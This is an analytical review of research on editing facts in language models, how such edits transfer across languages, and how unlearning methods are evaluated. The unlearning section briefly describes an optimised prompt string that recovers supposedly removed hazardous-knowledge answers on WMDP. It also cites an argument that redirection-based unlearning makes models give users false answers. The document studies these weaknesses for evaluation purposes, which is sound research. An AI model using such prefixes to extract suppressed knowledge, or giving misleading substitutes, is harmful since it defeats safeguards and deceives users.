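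That result does not depend on how well models handle negation, and it is consistent with the idea that a strong signal at the subject's name suppresses the original fact. That idea also explains why a question that offers the old answer as an option could bring it back. The result leaves open how specific the signal is, because suppressing the fact about Darrieux's language might not affect the fact about her birthplace.

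Questions that keep the subject but change the relation can test whether an edit responds to the subject's name alone, and Huang and colleagues asked some. After changing a model's answer about who OpenAI's chief scientist is, for example, they asked who its chief executive is. ROME and MEMIT preserved the original answers to such questions less well than the fine-tuning variant FT-M did, as one would expect if the edits responded to the name. But FT-M was also worse at inserting the new facts, so it may have preserved more of the original answers because it changed the model less.

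*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that a localised form of fine-tuning beats the leading editing methods by large margins and sustains 100,000 edits. Fine-tuning does not compute a separate key for the subject, so the argument from ROME's formula does not apply, and fine-tuning needs its own negation and same-subject tests.

The formula shows why rewording is a weak test for ROME and its descendants. A typical QAEdit record edits the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and tests the edit with "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Almost every word changes except the name, and the key consists of the name. The lookup will therefore fire on both questions, whether the model has a changed fact about a marriage or only a link from "Grete Stern" to "Horacio Coppola". The same can happen with any number of rewordings that keep the name. Reversing the question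 to ask for Coppola's wife removes the name, but Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores the two directions separately, so a failure there would be ambiguous too. A description that avoids the name would be a better test, as in the Porto example, provided the unedited model can already answer other questions about Stern from it.

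## Facts edited in one language and tested in another

An edit triggered only by a subject's name passes every test that rewords the prompt but keeps the name. Translation into another script is a harder test because it changes the name too. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, first used it to measure whether a model stores a fact once or several times. If someone edits a fact in English, the Russian answer should change only if the model uses the same stored fact for both languages. Matching answers without an edit are not enough to show this, because separate copies would also produce them.

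### Agreement without a shared fact

Ifergan and colleagues built CLIKE, a dataset of about 35,000 facts from Wikidata in 13 languages and 7 scripts. Each fact is a triple such as (Bach, city of birth, Leipzig), and each relation has three wordings in every language. Language models drafted the wordings, and professional translators or native speakers corrected them. The researchers tested models with 7 billion parameters, ranging from Mistral, trained mainly for English, to the multilingual BLOOM.

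The paper defines two measures. Let *KB(l)* be the set of facts that the model answers correctly in language *l*. Consistency from language *l* to language *m* is

C(l, m) = |KB(l) ∩ KB(m)| / |KB(l)|,

the share of facts known in *l* that the model also knows in *m*. To measure sharing, Ifergan and colleagues took 500 facts that a model knew in language *l* and edited each one to a false answer. They then counted how many of the successful edits also made the model give the false answer, suitably translated, in language *m*. They repeated this with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and the three sets of results correlated at 0.87.

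In every model, the average fact was known in more languages than an edit to it reached. The difference was largest between scripts. For pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM's average consistency was 36 percent, but only 8.4 percent of edits carried over. The two measures were closer within a script, where Mistral's consistency was 54.7 percent and 37.6 percent of edits carried over. Consistency was higher between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic-script ones, yet edits spread more among the Cyrillic-script ones. Even after developers trained a version of Mistral further on Hebrew, only 6 percent of English edits reached Hebrew and 10 percent of Hebrew edits reached English.

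The sharing measure understates sharing in two ways. First, it requires the model to have known the fact in the edited language but not in the test language, so an edit can count as unshared simply because the model never knew the fact in the second language. This must happen often, since the models knew 42.5 percent of the facts in at least one language but only 11.8 percent in the average language. A rough correction for BLOOM is to assume that every edit that crossed scripts concerned a fact the model knew in both languages. Edits then crossed for 8.4/36, or about 23 percent, of such facts, which is still a minority. Second, the measure does not count an edit as shared if it replaces the old answer in the second language with something other than the new answer.

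The measure probably overstates how much knowledge is shared between languages with the same script. English, French and Italian all spell "Bach" the same way, and often the false answer too. An edit triggered only by the spelling of the name would therefore carry over from English to Italian even if the two languages shared no stored fact. Ifergan and colleagues suspect that the grouping by script comes from how models split text into tokens. Mistral, a nominally English model, had the highest sharing within scripts, which fits this suspicion. The 37.6 percent figure is therefore as much evidence of shared spelling as of shared storage.

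If models do hold separate copies of a fact, the obvious source is training data that repeats well-known facts in many languages. Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with facts about 2,063 invented entities, which the model's earlier training data could not have contained. They wrote about 32,000 questions and answers on these entities and trained the 4.5-billion-parameter model XGLM on them. The material was split equally between English, German, Hindi, and Hindi written in Latin letters. Each entity appeared in only one of these forms, so any knowledge of it in the other three had to come from transfer.

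The model's answers conflicted least between English and German, more between English and Hindi in Latin letters, and most between English and Hindi in its own script. The two forms of Hindi have the same words and grammar, so the difference in their results comes from the script or from how familiar the model was with each. Arora and colleagues conclude that when a model gives consistent answers about real facts in distant languages, duplicated training data is the likely reason. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, still contradicted its English answer on 21 percent of parallel questions in German and 44 percent in Hindi.

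### How far an English edit reaches

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tried to explain why edits stop at language boundaries. They made English edits to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and tested them in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. AlphaEdit had the best scores for English edits to Llama on the CounterFact dataset:

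| AlphaEdit, edited in English | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (percent) | 96.99 | 89.61 | 58.74 | 54.08 | 57.86 |
| Average change in log-odds | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Efficacy is the same lenient score that Meng and colleagues used, which requires only that the new answer be more likely than the old one. This leniency matters more here than in English, because a model that has learned little about a subject in Hindi may in many cases assign the false answer a higher probability than the true one even before the edit.

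The second row of the table is more informative because it gives the change in ln(P(new)/P(old)) that the edit produced. The typical English edit multiplied the odds of the new answer over the old by about 2,600 in English, about 100 in German, 1.3 in Hindi and 1.2 in Chinese. The edit therefore had almost no effect in Hindi, although the Hindi score of 58.74 could be misread as a bit more than half the English effect.

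Other results in the paper show how high an edit can score when it does nothing. Verma and colleagues ran the three methods at several layers of Llama, and some combinations of method and layer changed the average log-odds in a language by no more than 0.1. Efficacy in those cases still ranged from 35 to 58 percent in Hindi and from 32 to 65 percent in Chinese. These scores aren't a true baseline, because a nearly unchanged average can hide shifts in both directions, but an ineffective edit could get much or all of AlphaEdit's score in these two languages.

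A failure to transfer also means little if the method doesn't work in the second language to begin with. When Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit the CounterFact facts directly in Hindi, the log-odds in Hindi rose by only 0.82, so some of the shortfall has nothing to do with transfer. ROME's results on another dataset, ZsRE, don't have this problem:

| ROME, change in log-odds | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
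|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited in English | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Edited in the language of the test | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.09 |

Here the method works about equally well in all five languages when the edit and the test use the same language. Less than a third of the effect carries over from English to German, and almost none to the other three languages. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the edits fail to transfer.

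AlphaEdit on Gemma does not fit the pattern, and general damage to the model explains its results better than transfer between languages does. English edits on CounterFact appeared to transfer very well, raising the log-odds by 13.8 in English, 8.6 in Hindi, 9.9 in Urdu and 6.1 in Chinese. But edits made in Urdu raised the log-odds by 12.8 in English and by only 1.9 in Urdu itself, which is hard to explain as transfer from Urdu. Before editing, a model normally gives the old answer a much higher probability than the new one. If editing flattens the model's predictions, that gap shrinks in every language, which raises the log-odds and is scored as success.

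Results in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the models can use a new English fact when they answer in Chinese. The researchers edited the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 in English and scored answers by their overlap with the correct one. ROME scored 96.1 in English and 49.9 in Chinese. A weak form of fine-tuning scored only 53.5 in English and 51.8 in Chinese, so a score of about 50 in Chinese probably means that the edit had no effect on the Chinese answers.

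Putting the new fact into the prompt with worked examples, without changing the weights, raised the Chinese score to 67.8. Wu and colleagues' method, X-KDE, reached 94.8. It trains the model to answer questions in one language using a description of an edit in another, then supplies the description when a question comes in. That training included Chinese answers, so the 94.8 partly reflects practice at answering in Chinese. Still, a model can often use a fact in Chinese after reading it in English, but mostly can't after its weights have been edited in English.

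### Splitting the gap in two

ROME's formula makes it possible to calculate what an English edit does when a question arrives in another language. Let *k₁* be the key for the subject's name in English and *k₂* the key for the same name in, say, Hindi. Let *v₁* be the value that the English edit installs, and let *r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁* be the change in output that this requires. The edited weights then give the Hindi key the output

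Ŵk₂ = Wk₂ + αr₁, where α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The number α is the share of the English change that reaches the Hindi key. If the two keys are identical, it is 1.

Now suppose that someone had edited the fact in Hindi instead. ROME would have searched for a different value, *v₂*, and written the change *r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂*. Verma and colleagues define the gap *g* as the difference between the output that a Hindi edit would have produced and the output that the English edit does produce:

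g = v₂ − Ŵk₂ = r₂ − αr₁.

They split *r₂* into a part along *r₁* and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥, where γ = (r₂·r₁)/‖r₁‖². Substituting this gives g = (γ − α)r₁ + r⊥, and because the two terms are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖².

The first term depends on how much of the update arrives. The second depends only on direction.

In an invented two-dimensional example, r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.5, 0.8) and α = 0.4. Then γ = 0.5 and r⊥ = (0, 0.8), so the gap is 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65. Changing α can remove at most 0.01 of this. The other 0.64 remains however well the keys match, because every multiple of r₁ has a second component of zero. If the keys matched perfectly, with α = 1, the gap would grow to 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, because the English change would overshoot the first component of r₂.

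In Llama, α for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 of 32. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 at every layer. At layer 20, where ROME made its edits, α was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. The perpendicular part was between 0.88 and 0.97 times as long as *r₁* in all four languages, so it made up most of the gap. Verma and colleagues conclude that the perpendicular part is the main obstacle to transfer.

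The size of the term alone doesn't support that conclusion. At layer 20 the perpendicular part was nearly the same for German (0.91) and Hindi (0.90), so it can't explain why edits made in English carry over to German but barely to Hindi. The share α can explain this, since it is about eight times as large for German as for Hindi.

The perpendicular part is also large within English. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared the change that ROME writes for the original English prompt with the changes it writes for other expressions of the same fact:

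| Expression of the same fact | Length of the perpendicular part relative to r₁ |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| English, with the relation reversed | 0.83 |
| German | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1.03 |

An English paraphrase alone produces about 70 percent of the mismatch measured for Chinese, and German is no further from the original than an English sentence that reverses the relation ("Y is the capital of X" becomes "the capital of X is Y"). Translation into Hindi, Urdu or Chinese adds an average of 0.25 to the mismatch, so language explains part of the effect. But most of it seems to come from how ROME finds its values. Many vectors would make the desired word likely after a given prompt, and changing the prompt or the output word leads the search to a different one. The vector *r₂* is therefore only one of the changes that would work in Hindi, and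 an English edit could be far from it and still succeed. Running the search twice on the same English prompt, from different starting points, would show how much of the mismatch is unrelated to language.

The gap predicts behaviour only weakly. Verma and colleagues compared it with how much worse an English edit did than an edit in the test language, and found correlations from 0.10 for Hindi and Chinese to 0.18 for Urdu. Another problem is that they measured the gap on ROME, whose English edits to Llama did poorly on CounterFact. The new answer became likelier than the old one in only 50.8 percent of cases in English, compared with 72.6 percent in German. If *v₁* doesn't reliably produce the new answer in English, its distance from *v₂* is a doubtful measure of what the English edit lacks in the other language.

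Verma and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that they had edited at the wrong layer. For each of 82 facts in each language, they chose whichever of seven layers gave the smallest perpendicular part, using information a real editor wouldn't have. The perpendicular part still fell only from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80.

They also tried to predict *r₂* from *r₁* with a linear model, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. At layer 20, none explained more than 4 percent of the variation in *r₂* across facts. The two changes still point partly the same way, with γ averaging between 0.20 and 0.47. The prediction score ignores anything that is the same for every fact, so the component that English and Hindi edits share may be mostly something ROME writes whatever the fact is.

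When MEMIT writes 50 facts at once, each edit can also affect the keys of the other 49. Verma and colleagues put these effects in a 50-by-50 matrix, with each edit's effect on its own translated subject on the diagonal. They then divided the overall size of the off-diagonal entries by that of the diagonal ones. The ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. Since there are 49 times as many off-diagonal entries, a ratio of 7, the square root of 49, would mean that the two kinds of entry were typically the same size. In Hindi and Urdu, a translated name was therefore affected at least as much by the average unrelated edit as by its own.

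### Bringing the keys together

If weak matching between keys is part of the problem, training the model to match them should help. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 of Llama on up to 2,000 parallel ZsRE facts. The training objective rewarded similar activations at the end of the subject's name when two prompts stated the same fact in different languages, and different activations when the facts differed. They then made English ROME edits on CounterFact as before. The last column below puts their average values into the formula for the gap, so it is only approximate:

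| Language of the test | Share reaching the key (α) | Perpendicular part | Efficacy (percent) | Squared gap, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6 → 61.2 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6 → 50.2 | 0.85 → 1.03 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7 → 59.2 | 0.81 → 0.97 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6 → 39.5 | 0.98 → 1.00 |

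The training changed the keys as intended, and α rose greatly. Efficacy rose in Urdu and Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi and fell by 11 points in German. Verma and colleagues take this as support for their analysis, because the perpendicular part remained large and the benefits were limited.

The details fit less well. After the training, α exceeded γ in all four languages, so the English change overshot, as in the invented example with identical keys. By the formula, the gap to a native edit should have widened in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese and narrowed slightly in German. Efficacy improved in Urdu and Chinese and got worse in German, the opposite of what those changes should produce. The size of the gap is evidently a poor guide to whether an edit works.

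The gains may not reflect better transfer either. Efficacy in English also rose, from 50.8 to 63.6 percent, so ROME may just have worked better on the retrained model. The training also lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every language on a multilingual test of whether one sentence implies another. On Gemma, ROME's scores fell in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer.

### Chinese and English edits side by side

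Most multilingual editing datasets are translations of English ones, so they are full of people and places that appear mainly in English training text. This could make models look more divided by language than they are. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) instead had a language model draft facts first in Chinese, with English versions, in 24 fields such as Chinese literature and history. After manual checks they had 1,010 pairs. They edited four models in Chinese, in English or in both.

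These are their results on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits, with MEMIT and with a related method called PMET:

| Method and language of the edit | Correct in Chinese (percent) | Correct in English (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT, English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| PMET, Chinese | 41.8 | 19.5 |
| PMET, English | 43.2 | 19.6 |

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that edits to Llama-3 transfer practically not at all between English and Chinese. They give no scores for the unedited model, but PMET's scores can stand in for them. These were almost the same whichever language the edits were in, about 42 percent in Chinese and 20 percent in English, so PMET's edits appear to have done nothing. The scores are above zero because the test gives credit for matching tokens, and the model probably guesses some of them. MEMIT's scores are about the same, at 44 percent for English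 edits tested in Chinese and 20 percent for Chinese edits tested in English, so the gap between them is not evidence that English edits transfer better.

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes. At layer 12, MEMIT's changes for Chinese and English edits of the same facts had a cosine similarity between 0.03 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they edited in both languages at once, the combined change was nearly the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They infer that models store knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces.

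The formulas show that weight changes can be nearly orthogonal even when the changes in output have a good deal in common. The weight change for a single fact is a column vector, the change in output, times a row vector that depends on the key. The cosine between two such matrices is therefore the cosine between the columns times the cosine between the rows. If the columns have a cosine of 0.3 and the rows 0.1, the matrices have a cosine of 0.03. Verma's averages for English and Chinese imply a cosine of about 0.29 between the changes in output, although they come from ROME at a different layer. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.02.

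The additivity also follows largely from MEMIT's formula. The matrices of keys and required changes for a bilingual batch are the two monolingual ones placed side by side, so their product is the sum of the two monolingual products. Only the inverse matrix in the formula prevents the update from being an exact sum, and it makes little difference when the keys to be protected outweigh the new ones. Two unrelated batches of English facts would also show additivity, so it can't show that the model stores facts separately for each language.

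### What models share, and where an edit lands

Studies that look directly at activations suggest that models share facts across languages, whereas the editing results alone suggest that models store facts separately for each language. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 on facts that each model answered correctly. They took the activation at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it at the same position while the model processed a prompt in another language.

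Suppose the English prompt asks for the capital of France and the Turkish prompt asks for the currency of Japan. If the inserted activation comes from a middle layer, the model should answer "Tokyo" in Turkish, because the activation changes "currency" to "capital" but leaves the subject and language unchanged. If it comes from a later layer, the model should answer "Tokyo" in English, because by then the activation also encodes the language of the answer. Fierro and colleagues found this order in XGLM and EuroLLM, with the relation first and the language later. Since a relation from an English prompt works on a subject from a Turkish one, they conclude that the representations of subjects and relations are largely independent of language, while the step that extracts the answer depends on it.

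*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits. The language-independent ones were more prominent in Claude than in a smaller model. Anthropic summarised this as a conceptual space that languages sometimes share. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* gives the example of asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The model first activates the same concept in each language, then produces the word in the language of the question.

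Equivalents of "small" are common in every language's training text, however, while a fact about one actress's mother tongue is likely to be much rarer. A shared feature may also have nothing to do with content. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. The features most consistently active in at least four of six languages just before the answer to a problem responded to the punctuation before the answer, to the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es"), and to the start of a reasoning step. A count of shared features would include all of these. Fierro's experiment is better evidence about facts because it changes which fact the model retrieves.

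An edit may fail to transfer between languages that share representations because the editing method writes in one place and the model stores the fact in another. Verma and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Hase and colleagues, note that the layer where these methods write need not be where the model stores the fact, and say that their results don't rule out shared multilingual representations. The mask experiments described earlier support this idea, since they suggest that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. A Hindi question whose key doesn't trigger the suppression would then retrieve the original fact, even if the model has only one copy. Fierro and colleagues add that feed-forward blocks in late layers help extract the answer in multilingual models, and recommend that editing methods change these blocks too.

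This reply is strong against any claim that failed edits prove separate storage, but weaker as a defence of the view that models store each fact once. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced Verma's mismatch only a little, though every layer tried still involved the same kind of weights and the same token. Ifergan and colleagues also fine-tuned all the middle layers of their models, without first locating anything, and the pattern across languages was much the same as with ROME and MEMIT. Arora's experiment is the hardest to reconcile with this reply. The model learned new facts through training on thousands of questions, so no editing method could have put them in the wrong place, yet they still transferred poorly from English to Hindi.

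The groups may disagree partly because they studied different facts and models. Fierro and colleagues kept only facts that a model answered correctly in the language being tested, while Ifergan's measure counts an edit as unshared if the model lacked the fact in the second language to begin with. All the editing and training experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that sharing between languages increases with model size or capability.

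A more direct test would vary the name and the language separately. An editor could change a fact in English and then ask about it in Chinese twice, once with the subject's name in Chinese characters and once in Latin letters. If the edit appears only with the Latin spelling, it transferred through that spelling. If it appears with both, the Chinese name must lead to something that the English edit changed.

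## Removed knowledge tested in other question formats

Changing a question's format can change the answer a model has to give. A model that knows where Marie Curie was born might have to write "Warsaw" in one format and pick the letter A in another. This makes format a demanding test for unlearning, which has failed if the model still reveals the knowledge in any format. In 2025, researchers built a benchmark called ORT and compared common unlearning methods across four formats. They found that success depended heavily on the form of the training material, and called this weakness *form-dependent bias*.

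### Two ways to suppress an answer

They compared methods from two families. The first trains the model to decline to answer. In *rejection tuning*, the developer collects questions about the target and trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know". *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead uses pairs of replies to make the refusal more likely relative to the original answer.

The second family lowers the probability of texts that contain the knowledge. *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights so that log p_θ(text) falls. Since a log-probability can fall without limit, the method has no natural stopping point, and too much of it ruins the model. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adds a brake. For a text *y* after a prompt *x*, its loss is

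L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = p_θ(y | x) / p_original(y | x)

and β is a constant. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes unlikely.

ORT tests a model's knowledge of 200 well-known people with questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and a format in which the model spells out the answer. On Meta's Llama-3, rejection tuning lowered the probability of the right answer by 58.12 percent in questions, 34.03 percent in fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5.67 percent in multiple choice.

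Rejection tuning trains a model on questions followed by refusals, so the model can learn to refuse whenever a question about the target appears. The refusal carries over only partly to unfinished sentences and multiple-choice items, which look like other kinds of task.

Gradient ascent and NPO instead make "Warsaw" unlikely after words about Curie. The training texts never use the letter A as an answer, so the objective doesn't directly lower its probability. To pick a letter, the model has to compare the options with what it has stored about Curie's birthplace and output the label of the best match. If Warsaw is still the best match, the model gives A a high probability, however unlikely the word "Warsaw" has become as the next token.

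The same gap can open within a single multiple-choice question, depending on how the tester reads off the answer. One way is to take the most probable letter,

argmax over letters ℓ of P(ℓ | question and options).

Another is to compare the texts of the options, averaging over their length in tokens:

argmax over answers a of (1/|a|) log P(a | question).

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that scoring answers by letter or by text can lead to opposite conclusions about whether unlearning worked. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After some further training on related material, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text. The NPO models in particular stayed low when scored by text.

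An attack on the prompt produced a similar gap between question formats. Feng and colleagues put an optimised string of tokens before each biology question, and accuracy rose to 53.9 percent when the model chose a lettered option, close to the original model's accuracy. When the model had to write the answer, accuracy was 26.3 percent. Guessing scores higher on multiple choice, but it can't fully explain the gap, because the string also made little difference to the written answers.

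The higher figure overstates the remaining knowledge if the attack supplied some of the answers itself. To test this, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a model deliberately overfitted to the biology questions, then gave the string to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. They recommend keeping such injected information to a minimum and reporting leakage separately for every format. Plain changes of format, like ORT's, inject less information than optimised strings, though a multiple-choice question always includes the right answer among its options.

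### A floor under multiple choice

ORT's three percentages are not directly comparable because guessing limits how far a multiple-choice score can fall. A model with no information about Curie will rarely write "Warsaw" in answer to an open question, but with four options it will still give the right letter a probability of about 25 percent. Llama-3 started at 71.48 percent in multiple choice. If each question has four options, complete forgetting would lower that score by 46.48 points, so the largest relative drop to expect is 65 percent. For open questions, it is close to 100 percent.

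The correction is to divide the loss by the distance to the floor. With *s₀* for the score before unlearning, *s₁* for the score after it and *g* for the score from guessing,

share forgotten = (s₀ − s₁) / (s₀ − g).

A cut of 5.67 percent from 71.48 is 4.05 points, or 8.7 percent of the 46.48 points above the floor of 25. The figures for questions and blanks hardly change, because their floors are near zero. Rejection tuning appeared about ten times as effective in questions as in multiple choice before this correction and appears nearly seven times as effective after it, so most of the difference remains.

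The 25 percent floor is only an estimate. Someone who has never heard of a person can often rule out an implausible option, which raises the floor. If the floor were 40 percent on these questions, rejection tuning would have removed 12.9 percent of the removable score. The floor can also be lower, since a damaged model may put much of its probability on tokens that aren't option letters. Testing a model that has never seen the facts would measure the floor directly, but it is hard to train a version of Llama-3 that has never read about 200 famous people.

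### Forgetting and general damage

A falling score may also mean that the model has become worse at everything, so ORT also tests knowledge that the model should keep. On Mistral, scores for this retained knowledge fell as well, so part of the apparent forgetting there is general damage. In a hypothetical case, if the score on the target facts fell from 80 to 40 and the score on the retained facts fell from 80 to 60, roughly half of the 40-point loss would be unrelated to the target. Both scores have to come from the same question format, because the damage may affect written answers more than multiple-choice answers, or the reverse.

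Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, attribute such damage to methods that penalise every token of the target texts alike, including common words the model needs everywhere. They also found that models often produced supposedly removed answers again when prompted to focus on particular keywords in the question. Much of the knowledge therefore remained, and unlearning had mainly weakened the link from those keywords to the answer.

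In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark by extracting claims from scientific papers and writing up to eight questions about each. The questions come in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. They divided the questions into two sets about the same claims, ran the unlearning method on one set, and tested the model on both. If the method removes the claims, scores on both sets should fall.

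These are their results on computer science papers for *gradient difference*, which combines gradient ascent on the target questions with ordinary training on questions the model should still answer. The last column covers claims the model should still know, taken from papers that the original papers cite.

| Model and set used for unlearning | Set 1 (percent correct) | Set 2 (percent correct) | Claims to keep (percent correct) |
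|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, set 1 | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 90.8 → 84.2 |
| OLMo, set 2 | 94.2 → 78.4 | 89.2 → 83.6 | 90.8 → 84.5 |
| Llama-3, set 1 | 93.7 → 74.1 | 77.6 → 80.0 | 86.0 → 80.4 |
| Llama-3, set 2 | 93.7 → 88.8 | 77.6 → 37.9 | 86.0 → 65.5 |

In the first row, the targeted set lost 36 points and the other set lost 1, which supports the paper's conclusion that current methods suppress surface patterns and leave the claim in place. The third row also supports this conclusion. In the fourth row, the targeted set lost 40 points, but the claims to keep lost 21, so about half of the effect looks like damage. The second row contradicts the general pattern, since the untargeted set lost more than the targeted one.

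Results on medical papers go further in the other direction. When Paul and colleagues applied NPO with extra training on retained material to Llama-3, using set 1, the model's score fell from 71.9 to 26.7 percent on that set and from 56.5 to 15.4 percent on set 2. Its score on claims to keep rose from 63.3 to 70.2 percent. However, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 64.8 to 47.3 percent, so the unlearning was not as close to ideal as the other scores alone suggest. The score on claims to keep is a poor control because the method trains on questions of that kind, which may have given the model practice. The 15.4 percent on set 2 is also suspicious, because most of the questions list a few possible answers and guessing should score roughly a quarter or more. A model scoring that far below chance is either avoiding the right answers or no longer answering in the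 required form.

The design of the benchmark may also make unlearning look more superficial than it would be on ordinary text. Many of the answers the methods learned to suppress were single letters or the word "True", and making "C" unlikely after one question does little to remove knowledge of the claim behind it. Some claims are also easy to guess. One is that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its ranking of skills in English but worsens it in other languages. Many people in the field would expect this without reading the paper. A model that still answers such a question correctly after unlearning may have worked out the answer rather than remembered it.

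### Redirecting a name to someone else

ORT's creators designed *Rank-one Concept Redirection* (ROCR) to address form-dependent bias. Whether the prompt is a question, a blank or a list of options, the model has to process the person's name, which activates the concept of that person. ROCR makes the same kind of rank-one weight update as ROME, but aims to make the name activate the concept of somebody else. If "Marie Curie" activates the concept of a footballer, the model should give the footballer's birthplace when asked for Curie's, in any format. The method requires no training run.

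ROCR suppressed the right answers better than the older methods in most formats. In multiple choice, however, it lowered their probability only from 71.48 percent to about 54 percent, a relative reduction of 24.50 percent that left it at more than twice the level of guessing. If 25 percent is taken as the floor expected from guessing, ROCR removed 37.7 percent of the score above that floor. This is over four times as much as rejection tuning removed, but it still fails the standard that ORT was built to apply. If the true floor were 40 percent, the share removed would rise to 55.6 percent, still short of complete forgetting.

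Multiple choice may be hard for ROCR because the correct answer is among the options. Redirecting Curie's name may leave the link from "Warsaw" back to Curie intact, since models can store the two directions of a fact separately. The footballer's birthplace may also be missing from the options, which would leave the model without the answer that the redirection favours. Adding it as an option would help decide between these explanations. If the model then picked it, the redirection would work in multiple choice too, and the earlier result would be partly due to the choice of options.

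Whether redirection counts as forgetting depends on the purpose of the unlearning. For a developer who wants to keep users from obtaining certain facts, a wrong answer may work as well as no answer. But the method adds a new association to Curie's name and leaves the facts about her in the model. A question that doesn't name her, such as one about the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, could still retrieve them.

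Even redirection that works perfectly is open to an objection. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearners Can Lie* that replacing removed facts with plausible substitutes misleads users more than admitting uncertainty would. They define an honest unlearned model as one that has lost the knowledge and consistently acknowledges that it can't answer. ROCR doesn't aim to meet the second condition. It is closer to editing than to forgetting, and it makes the model produce false statements about a real person. That may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, but for somebody who has asked a company to delete their personal data, it could be worse than the original problem.

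### What remains inside the model

Researchers can measure the floor that ORT has to estimate by testing models on invented people. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions about fictitious authors. Researchers train one model on all the authors and another, the *retain-only model*, on all except those to be forgotten. The retain-only model shows how a model behaves when it has never had the knowledge.

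TOFU's criterion compares the outputs of the unlearned model with those of the retain-only model, and the unlearning passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference (p > 0.1). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing gives little evidence about whether the same information can be accessed in other ways. Finding no difference is also weaker evidence than showing that the two models are alike, particularly when the test uses few questions.

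*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step audit to examine the activations of 398 publicly released models from which eight methods had removed knowledge of TOFU authors.

1. Ask about a forgotten author without giving the name, and keep only the prompts for which the model doesn't produce the name in its answer.
2. Translate activations from the middle and later layers into words, using a linear approximation of what the remaining layers would do to them.
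3. Count the author as accessible if any part of the name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any position examined.

If *A* is the share of prompts with an accessible author, the score is

(A_unlearned − A_retain-only) / (A_original − A_retain-only).

This score has the same form as the correction for guessing, but uses a measured baseline. A score of 1 means the name appears inside the model as often as it did before unlearning, and 0 means it appears no more often than in a model never trained on text about the author.

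| Method | Models above the retain-only level (percent) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 100 | 1.00 |
| DPO towards refusals | 87 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 85 | 0.62 |
| RMU | 83 | 0.88 |
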